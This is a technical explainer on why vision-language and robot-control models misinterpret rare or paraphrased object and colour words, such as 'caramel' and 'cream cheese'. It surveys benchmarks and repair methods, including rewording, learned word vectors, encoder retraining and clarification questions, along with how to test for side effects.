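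The researchers then asked for a different object in an otherwise familiar scene. Three policies still went to the original target's place. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so for them "butter" worked like the name of a spot on the table.

π0.5 still linked the name to the object. By a stricter count, it reached 29 of 200 moved objects. That number fell to zero when the researchers stopped the image vectors from receiving information from the instruction, and rose to 64 when they instead blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action. The direct route had been directing the arm toward the remembered place. π0 made no correct reaches after either change.

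### Thousands of paraphrases

One part of LIBERO has ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven versions of robot policies on 4,092 paraphrases of these ten instructions. Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. π0.5 dropped from 97.6% to 71.4%, and VLA-Adapter from 98.2% to 46.3%. The shared scene probably explains why wording mattered so much more here than in *LIBERO-Plus*.

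Replacing the object's name lowered success the most. When a paraphrase did this, as in "range" for "stove", success was 19.8 to 51.0 points lower than when it kept the name. Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints such as "The stove is still off."

Most of these paraphrases changed more than one thing. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), only 259 of the 4,092 changed the object wording alone. Some replacements were also broader than the original word. One example replaces "bowl" with "container", which could describe several objects in a cluttered scene, so a failure with such a word is not necessarily the robot's mistake.

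To find out why the robots failed, Kim and colleagues compared the arm's path in failed episodes with the average path in successful ones. They used dynamic time warping, a method that matches the points of two paths even if one movement is slower. If a failed path was farther from the average than any successful path, they concluded that the robot had misidentified the task. They classified between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures this way, depending on the policy.

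The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an unusual path does not show which object the arm reached. Two thirds of GR00T's failures with the cabinet synonyms came after it had reached the right bowl. If the robot then knocked the bowl over or hovered beside it until time ran out, its path could differ from every successful one, and the method would count this as a misidentified task even though the robot had chosen the right bowl.

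More recent policies still vary widely on these paraphrases, with success rates from 51.2% to 82.2% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026). The policy with the highest average on *LIBERO-Plus* ranked only fourth on the paraphrases, so a good score for general robustness is weak evidence that a policy handles unfamiliar words well.

### Cream cheese or blue box

A robot can learn a wrong word meaning from a simulator. Tsagkas and colleagues report that in LIBERO, the object called "cream cheese" is a featureless blue box. Their policy uses a frozen VLM, which robot training does not change, to locate the object named in an instruction. The VLM could not find the cream cheese because nothing in the scene looked like it. For their LIBERO tests, they took the objects' positions from the simulator instead.

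A policy that can adjust its word meanings during training could learn that "cream cheese" means a blue box. It would then do well in LIBERO, where the cream cheese is always that box, but might fetch the wrong thing in a real kitchen. This prediction is based on how the simulator labels its objects, and Tsagkas and colleagues do not report testing it.

Such a test needs two new objects of the same size and shape, so that both are equally easy to grasp. One is a white carton with a realistic cream cheese label, and the other is a plain box in a slightly different blue from LIBERO's cream cheese box. In a simulator, the tester can make both by putting different surfaces on the same box model. People should first confirm that they would call the carton "cream cheese" but would not use that name for the blue box.

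One object sits where LIBERO normally puts the cream cheese, and the other sits elsewhere. They swap places in half of the trials. The tester gives two instructions in the same scenes.

| What guides the robot | Choice for "cream cheese" | Choice for "white carton" |
|---|---|---|
| The right meaning | Carton | Carton |
| "Cream cheese" means blue box | Blue box | Carton |
| A preference for blue objects | Blue box | Blue box |
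| The remembered place of the cream cheese | Whichever object is there | No clear prediction |

Testing an invented word in the same scenes would show whether the robot chooses the blue box for any unfamiliar name. If it chooses the blue box in 18 of 20 trials with "cream cheese", it is unlikely to be guessing, because guessing would produce that result in only about one of 5,000 sets of 20 trials. The tester should still repeat the test with other cartons and blue boxes, because the label on one carton may be hard to see.

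If the test confirms the wrong meaning, more pairs of objects can show how far it extends. With a blue ball and a red box on the table, the robot's choice for "cream cheese" indicates whether colour or shape matters more. Changing the box's colour in small steps, as in the colour-chip test, shows the colour at which the word stops applying.

### What counts as evidence

To show that a robot has the wrong meaning for a word, a tester needs a scene in which people agree on the right object and the robot can handle both that object and the wrong one. The robot must repeatedly go to the same wrong kind of object, wherever that object is placed. It should stop doing so when the tester changes the instruction but not the scene, and it should not make the same choice when given an invented word.

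By this standard, Kurihara and Sunamoto provide good evidence that the landmark synonyms had roughly the right meaning, since the robot chose correctly and the controls ruled out a default choice. *LIBERO-PRO* shows that movements hardly depended on the instruction. *LIBERO-Para* shows that unfamiliar object names cause failures, but not which objects the robots chose. The orange juice case may involve a wrong meaning, but the count of disturbed objects can't establish that.

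None of these studies shows a robot taking a rare word for a similar one, as in the caramel example. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. In π0, an object's name consistently referred to a place, which fits the training scenes but leads the robot to the wrong object once things have moved. However, this happened with ordinary names, and the error was about location. The cream cheese test would be a good place to look for a confusion between similar words, because the simulator's mislabelled box already suggests a likely wrong meaning.

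## Correcting a wrong meaning

When tests confirm that a model takes "caramel" to mean yellow, the easiest fix is to leave the model unchanged and give it a different word. If no other word works, developers can adjust the model's vector for "caramel", retrain a larger part of the model, or have the system ask what the user means. Rewording takes almost no effort, while questions take up users' time for as long as the product is in use.

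### Rewording the request

A program between the user and the model can replace "caramel" with "light brown" before the model receives the request. Parashar and colleagues did this with object names, replacing each with the synonym that occurs most often in the training captions. CLIP models recognised the objects better with these synonyms than with visual descriptions from GPT. The swap also used fewer resources, because a list of synonyms is shorter than a set of descriptions. It also helped image generators such as DALL-E 3 depict some rare things that they had drawn wrongly when given the original names.

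The replacement has to cover the same things as the original word, which the colour-chip test can check. Suppose people call 20 chips caramel, and the model picks 60 chips for "brown", including 18 of those 20. Recall is 0.90, but precision is only 0.30, so a robot told to fetch the brown block might bring a chocolate-coloured one. If the model picks 24 chips for "light brown" and 16 of them are among the 20, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.80. In the earlier example, two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.75 on both measures, so "light brown" is about as good a substitute as anyone could expect.

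The program must also recognise when "caramel" is a colour. Otherwise "pour the caramel over the ice cream" becomes "pour the light brown over the ice cream".

If there is no good synonym, a definition may help. *K-LITE* (2022) looks up each name in two public dictionaries, WordNet and Wiktionary, and gives the model the name followed by what it finds there, so that common words explain the rare one. It also adds these explanations during training, so the model practises using them. Without such practice, a definition can make results worse, as when written class descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection scores. For "caramel", the program would also have to choose the colour sense over the sweet.

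Choosing the best phrase by hand is slow if there are hundreds of words to repair. Choi and Greer (2025), in *Beyond General Prompts*, automated the choice for a detector, OWLv2, that had mistaken sunglasses for goggles. On a worksite where people need eye protection, that mistake could be dangerous. GPT-4o wrote 15 phrases for goggles and 15 for each of the two classes that the detector might confuse with them, glasses and sunglasses. Each goggles phrase t then received the score

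score(t) = cos(t, T) − max cos(t, c)

where T is the vector for "goggles" and c runs over all the phrases for the confusing classes. A phrase scores well if it is close to the intended meaning and far from even its nearest competitor.

The winning phrase, "safety goggles", raised the detector's average precision from 0.26 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score subtracted the average similarity to the competitors instead of the highest, the winning phrase was "swimming goggles". These were the wrong kind for the dataset, and average precision rose only to 0.36. Searching for all 15 phrases at once gave 0.43, less than "safety goggles" alone, because each extra phrase was another chance to detect the wrong thing.

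The score compares texts with each other and doesn't use pictures. Of the 15 phrases, 14 contained the word "goggles", and the exception, "protective eyewear", came last under both versions of the score. This is expected because the score favours phrases similar to the original name. For the same reason, it would probably rank "caramel-coloured" above "light brown" and so keep the word that causes the problem.

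Trying the phrases on labelled pictures avoids this problem. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *The Solution for CVPR2024 Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge*, did so with ten nuImages pictures per class. Replacing "personal mobility" with "small kick scooter" raised the number of correct detections from three to nine. However, they chose and scored each phrase on the same ten pictures. The highest-scoring phrase for "debris" was "indicator warning board with wooden frame", which may describe what was in those pictures but is not what "debris" means.

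Averaging the scores of several phrases, as a developer might do when unsure which to use, can give worse results than using one phrase. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) found this in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*. They had a small version of CLIP choose among the regions that a detector had marked as people in 263 photographs, using six phrases such as "a person", "a human" and "a pedestrian". When they averaged the six scores for each region, the choice often moved to part of a person or to the background, even where a single phrase had picked out a person correctly.

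Averaging scores across phrases favours whatever fits all the phrases moderately well. Suppose a caramel-coloured block scores 0.30 for "light brown", 0.23 for "caramel" and 0.22 for "toffee", while a cardboard box behind it scores 0.26 for all three. Using "light brown" alone would select the block, but averaging selects the box, because the block's average is only 0.25.

Deka and colleagues supported this finding with example pictures but did not score the choices against correct answers, so it is unclear how often averaging does harm. Their six phrases also included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", which should pick out different people. "A person" and "a human" led to different choices in 17% of photographs, but both choices may be correct, since the average photograph had seven candidates, most of them presumably people. The safest course is to use the one phrase that does best on pictures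 with known answers.

### Adjusting the vector of one word

Rewording fails if no phrase in the language matches the shade. Anyone with access to the model's internals can then keep the word and correct its vector, using pictures of what the word should mean.

Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023), in *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, added one new vector to the model's vocabulary for each class they wanted to correct. The new vector starts as a copy of the original name's vector, or as the average of its pieces' vectors if the name has several pieces. Training on labelled pictures then changes only this new vector, leaving the text encoder and the vectors for all other words as they were.

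They tested this with CLIP on 11 datasets. In each, they learned names for half of the classes, using 16 pictures per class. Average accuracy on those classes rose from 69.4% to 82.8%. It stayed at 74.2% on the other half, since none of their vectors had changed. Another method, which learns replacements for the words around the name ("a photo of a"), did about as well on the trained classes (82.6%) but reduced accuracy on the others to 64.1%.

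Rare words gained the most from new name vectors. In OWL-ViT, a detector that had already been trained further on the more common classes of a large object dataset, the new vectors raised average precision from 17.7 to 28.5 on classes with at most ten training pictures, but only from 34.4 to 35.6 on classes with more than 100. The learned vectors for rarer classes also tended to lie farther from the original ones, which fits the view that models often place rare words badly.

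A learned vector can also show what was wrong with the old name. Parisot and colleagues compared the learned vectors with those of about 3,000 object names. The vector for "postbox" had moved closest to "mailbox", and the one for "wall socket" to "outlet", presumably because most of the model's training captions were American. In such cases, a developer could switch to the more familiar word. But "bell pepper" had moved slightly closer to "vegetable" than to its own name, and "cymbal" to "musical instrument". A vector that works for a given set of pictures may thus have become too general.

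The same could happen with "caramel". If all 16 pictures show caramel-coloured blocks on the same table, the new vector may come to represent blocks or that table. The pictures should therefore show many kinds of objects in different light, and the alternatives during training should include yellow, brown and tan things. The method does relatively poorly with only one or two pictures.

A new vector for "caramel" doesn't change the vector for "yellow", so a robot asked for the yellow block will choose the same block as before. But if the new vector is too broad, a program that picks the best label for each object may start to label yellow and brown things "caramel".

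#### A correction that applies only where needed

Skantze and Willemsen (2021), in *CoLLIE*, correct a word's meaning after the text encoder has done its work, so that a repair for "caramel block" can carry over to "caramel cup". Their method transforms the vector T of a whole phrase in two parts:

f(T) = T + s(T) × a(T)

The method learns an adjustment and a scaling factor without changing CLIP itself. The adjustment a(T) is the direction and distance by which the phrase should move. To learn it, the method subtracts the text's vector from the picture's in each example and fits a linear rule that predicts this difference from the text. The scaling factor s(T) is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much of the adjustment to apply. It should be close to 1 for phrases like those in the examples and close to 0 for everything else. The method trains it on the taught phrases, with a target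 of 1, and the 1,000 most common English nouns, with a target of 0.

Vectors in this version of CLIP have 512 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first measures yellowness and the second brownness. The phrase "caramel block" has the vector (0.8, 0.3), and a picture of the correct block has (0.4, 0.7). The adjustment is the picture's vector minus the phrase's, (−0.4, +0.4). Adding it with a scaling factor of 1 makes the phrase's vector equal to the picture's. "Caramel cup" is similar enough to "caramel block" to get a factor of perhaps 0.9, so its vector changes by (−0.36, +0.36), while "shoe" gets a factor near 0 and barely changes.

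Skantze and Willemsen tested the method by teaching CLIP 50 made-up names for photographed things such as animals and vehicles. For each name, CLIP ranked 200 pictures, and the score was 1 divided by the rank of the right one. The average score would be 1 if the right picture always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. The table gives the average scores after five examples per name.

| Names tested | CLIP alone | Adjustment without scaling | Adjustment with scaling |
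|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 made-up names | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The original names of the same things | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| The names of other things | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

The paper's text gives a score of 0.70 for the original names with scaling, but its table gives 0.75. One example per made-up name was enough for a score of 0.62. Without scaling, the method learned the new names just as well but ruined performance on the original ones. Scaling protects less well when there are many corrections, and after 150 made-up names the score for other things fell to 0.52.

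In another test, the method learned names for 17 abstract shapes, each in one colour, and then had to find the same shapes in other colours. It scored 0.86, compared with 0.32 for CLIP alone. After learning what "the red giraffe" looked like, it could find the blue one, because the correction had changed the shape part of the meaning but not the colour part.

"Caramel" needs the opposite, a correction that changes the colour and leaves the shapes alone. The list of 1,000 nouns is a weak point here. Training on it keeps the scaling factor low for "shoe" and "house", but does little to protect other colour words. "Yellow block" is very similar to "caramel block". If its vector is (0.9, 0.1) and it gets a factor of 0.6, it moves to (0.66, 0.34), a good part of the way toward brown, and the repair damages "yellow". Adding phrases such as "yellow block", "brown cup" and "tan sofa" to the list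 should prevent this, though Skantze and Willemsen did not test colour corrections.

### Retraining on other wordings

Correcting words one by one becomes impractical when a whole group of users speaks differently from the training data. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An et al., 2025) measures this problem in 17 models that generate images or video. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a man selling eggplant" and, in Indian English, "a man selling brinjal". The reference dialect is Standard American English, and the other five are African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Two speakers of the dialect had to confirm that the prompts in each pair meant the same and that the dialect version was unambiguous, which left 4,200 prompts.

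The researchers scored how well each picture matched the standard prompt, whichever prompt had produced it. The drop from one dialect word is then

drop = (score with standard word − score with dialect word) / score with standard word

For prompts of about six words or fewer, human ratings dropped by 20% to 48%, depending on the model. The paper's summary gives a range of 32% to 48%, but its table shows smaller drops for several models. In longer prompts the drop was 7% to 33%, probably because the other words help to identify the unfamiliar one. On an automatic score, British words caused much smaller drops than Indian or Chicano ones in nearly all the models. When a dialect word also has a standard meaning, the models tended to choose the standard one even if it made no sense. For example, one model failed to draw a car for "a man driving his whip", although "whip" means a car in African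 American English.

Their repair retrains only the text encoder. It starts from pairs of prompts and minimises

1 − cos(E(dialect prompt), E₀(standard prompt))

where E is the encoder in training and E₀ a frozen copy of the original. This pulls "brinjal" toward the place where "eggplant" already was. On its own, it would also pull "whip" toward "car" in a sentence about a lion tamer. The training therefore includes prompts that use such words in their standard sense, and penalises any change in their vectors. A further penalty applies if ordinary captions become more or less similar to a set of reference pictures than they were before.

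The table compares this repair with others for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores come from an automatic measure of how well the picture matches the text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Change | Dialect prompts | Ordinary captions | Standard sense of ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 translates each prompt | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Retrain the part that draws the picture | 60.9 | 65.0 | 52.1 |
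| Retrain the text encoder on word pairs only | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
| Retrain the text encoder with both safeguards | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

With both safeguards, dialect prompts scored about as well as their standard versions had in the original model (77.9). The model's score fell by 0.7 points on ordinary captions and 1.7 on the standard sense of ambiguous words. Without the safeguards, dialect prompts improved just as much, but the model lost more than a third of its score on the ambiguous words, which a test of dialect prompts alone would not have shown.

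Rewording a prompt by translating it out of dialect can go wrong. In Singaporean English, "a guy feeling blur" means a guy who is confused, but the language model rewrote it as "a blurry guy". It also changed "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, to "math", treating it as a misspelling. Sometimes it improved a sentence's grammar but left the unfamiliar word unchanged. A system usually can't identify which prompts are in dialect, so it has to rewrite all of them, including those that were fine.

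To apply this training to "caramel", a developer would pair "a caramel sofa" with "a light brown sofa", and "a caramel cup" with "a light brown cup". The developer would also include phrases such as "caramel sauce" to preserve the food sense. The corrected colour meaning could be no more precise than "light brown", the phrase it is trained to match. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on image generators rather than on models that find objects, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same kind of text encoder as CLIP, so the method may well work for object-finding models too.

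#### When a robot knows the word but misuses it

Retraining a robot on varied instructions can also help. After training with one extra name for the cabinet, GR00T N1.7 completed its task with four other names as well. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026) avoids the need for varied instructions by changing how the instruction affects the robot's movements.

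The paper first examines why paraphrased instructions fail. In one policy, VLA-Adapter, replacing the signal from a paraphrase with the signal from the standard instruction, just before the last block of the action module, raised success from 60% to 96%. The paper also compares the movements that paraphrases produced with those for all ten standard instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the right task 68% of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94% for π0.5, where chance is 10%. These two policies had therefore usually identified the task, but the unfamiliar wording disturbed the movement. For a small policy called SmolVLA, the figure was only 52%, so paraphrases may often have misled it about the task as well.

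In these policies, the model processes the instruction together with the camera image, so the same instruction produces different signals in different scenes. The repair adds T5, a language model that takes only the instruction as input and does not change during training. The robot's action module then learns from scratch to combine T5's output with the image, using only the standard instructions. On the 4,092 paraphrases of *LIBERO-Para*, success rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. For π0.5, which already handled paraphrases well, it rose only from 73.6% to 75.6%, and success with standard instructions fell from 93% to 91%. Doubling the training time reversed this drop.

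VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA improved this much only when a fixed sentence, "perform the task", replaced the instruction on its old route. When VLA-Adapter received the instruction by both routes, it kept using the old one, and its success rate hardly changed (47.3%).

This repair is worth trying if the robot approaches the right block on hearing "caramel" but then fumbles. It does little if the robot approaches a yellow block because it interprets "caramel" as yellow. T5 learned its word meanings from text, and if it also places "caramel" near "yellow", the robot will receive the wrong meaning more reliably than before.

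### Asking when the word is in doubt

Developers cannot correct the meaning of every word in advance. A system could ask the user or decline to act when the model's confidence is low, but this would miss some errors. Confidence measures how far the best candidate is ahead of the others according to the meaning the model has learned. If that meaning is wrong but stable, the model can choose the wrong candidate with high confidence.

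In the earlier calculation, the yellow block had a probability of 0.88. If someone removes the correct block, the yellow block's probability rises to 0.999, even though none of the remaining blocks is correct. Asking the model several times doesn't help either, because if the meaning it has learned is stable, it gives the same answer each time.

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) measured how well a CLIP model's highest probability separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On ImageNet, a wrong answer had a lower probability than a right one in 81% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On satellite photographs, which CLIP classified correctly only 36% of the time, the figure was 64%. Confidence was thus a poor indicator of errors on a task that the model did badly, and the same may well be true for rare words.

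ViLU is a small additional network that learns from examples of right and wrong answers to predict the probability that the model has made an error. It receives the vector of the picture, the vector of the label the model chose, and a mixture of all the candidate labels' vectors, weighted by their relevance to the picture. The mixture can show that another label is also a close match, such as "American Eskimo dog" for a picture labelled "Siberian husky". On ImageNet, ViLU ranked an incorrect answer as less certain than a correct one 90% of the time.

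That result required labelled answers from the same dataset. Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU on general web captions and applied it to 12 new datasets. When the alarm was set to recognise 95% of one kind of answer, it misjudged 68.6% of the other kind, compared with 70.5% for plain confidence. The paper's text describes this as an improvement on all 12 datasets, but in its table ViLU did worse on four. To train the alarm for "caramel", a developer would need labelled examples of the error, which are usually better used to correct the word's vector. A trained alarm makes more sense when the developer can't change the model.

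#### Deciding when to ask

The word in a request can be a better sign of a wrong meaning than the model's confidence. A system can keep a list of words that are rare in the training data or have failed a test, and treat any request that contains one as doubtful. It can also run the request twice, once with "caramel" and once with "light brown", and check whether the model picks different objects. This comparison will give false alarms when several objects fit equally well, as when "a person" and "a human" lead the model to different people in a crowd.

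Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. If p is the probability of a wrong choice, C the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question, asking pays when

p × C > c

assuming that the answer settles the matter. Suppose fetching the wrong block wastes 60 seconds and a question takes 10. The system should ask whenever p is above one in six. The model's own confidence of 0.88 implies that p is 0.12, so it would not ask. But if tests have shown that it picks the wrong block in 80% of scenes with a yellow rival, the expected loss is 48 seconds, and it should ask every time such a scene comes up. The error rate from testing is the right number to use, because the confidence comes from the faulty meaning.

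The question must also show the user what the model has understood. The robot should point to the yellow block, or highlight it on a screen, and ask "This one?" If it asks "Do you want the caramel block?" instead, the user will say yes and the robot will pick up the yellow one. If the user says no to the yellow block and points to the right one, the system can use this as a labelled example to adjust the word's vector.

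#### Showing as well as telling

A user can also prevent the misunderstanding by demonstrating the task while giving the instruction. Yu and Mooney (2022) tested this in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* with a simulated arm that had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. Demonstrations alone are ambiguous. If someone puts a cup into a red container at the front left of the table, the rule might be to use the red container, the front one or the left one. The instruction makes clear which rule is meant, and the demonstration shows what an unfamiliar object word refers to.

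The researchers trained the policy, called DeL-TaCo, on 198 tasks and tested it on 102 others that involved new objects, colours and shapes. Each new task came with one instruction, one demonstration, or both.

| What the robot received | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |

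A policy that received only demonstrations needed further training on 50 demonstrations of each new task to match the 25.8%. All these success rates are low. A robot arm that put a random object into a random container without ever fumbling would succeed 16.7% of the time, and a policy trained directly on the 102 test tasks reached 69.3%. The gains from combining words with a demonstration are also only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The results support combining them, but the policy that used both was far from ready for household use.

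For "caramel", the user would pick up the correct block while saying "Put the caramel block in the box". A yellow block should also be on the table, because a demonstration with only a blue block as the alternative would not correct the original error.

### Checking for damage

Every repair changes more than the developer intended, so the tests have to cover other words and scenes too. The invented figures below compare two repairs by the share of scenes in which the robot takes the right object. The two look equally good in the first row.

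| Test | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caramel", scenes like the repair examples | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| "Caramel", new objects, rooms and lighting | 20% | 90% | 45% |
| "Yellow" | 98% | 97% | 70% |
| "Brown" | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| "Tan" | 85% | 84% | 60% |
| "Caramel sauce" | 94% | 93% | 50% |

Repair B has taught the robot something about the particular blocks in the examples and has also changed the meanings of words for neighbouring colours. This could happen if the examples showed only one set of blocks and the training did nothing to keep the meanings of other words fixed.

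The second row matters most, because the original error also stayed hidden in familiar scenes. Before the repair begins, the developer should set aside some objects, rooms and lamps to use only for this test. The set should also include scenes without a competing yellow object, and scenes with no caramel-coloured object, where the right response is to take nothing. The colour-chip test is worth repeating for all four colour words, because it can show that the border of "yellow" has moved before the change is large enough to affect the choice between two blocks.

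The retest should also include an invented word. As a side effect, the GR00T repair sent the robot to the cabinet's bowl for about half of the nonsense requests. If the model now picks the caramel-coloured block for "the dax block" much more often than before, the repair has made that block a new default, which may explain part of the improvement for "caramel".

Small losses take many scenes to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that "yellow" has fallen from 95% to 90%, a tester would need about 430 scenes before the repair and another 430 after it. Using the same scenes both times usually takes far fewer, because the tester can ignore those where the result stayed the same. Suppose the robot's result for "yellow" changes in 14 of 100 scenes, from right to wrong in 12 and from wrong to right in two. If the repair had no real effect on "yellow", a split at least that uneven would occur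 only about 1.3% of the time. The developer should then add yellow objects to the repair examples, or fall back on "light brown", which leaves the model as it was.
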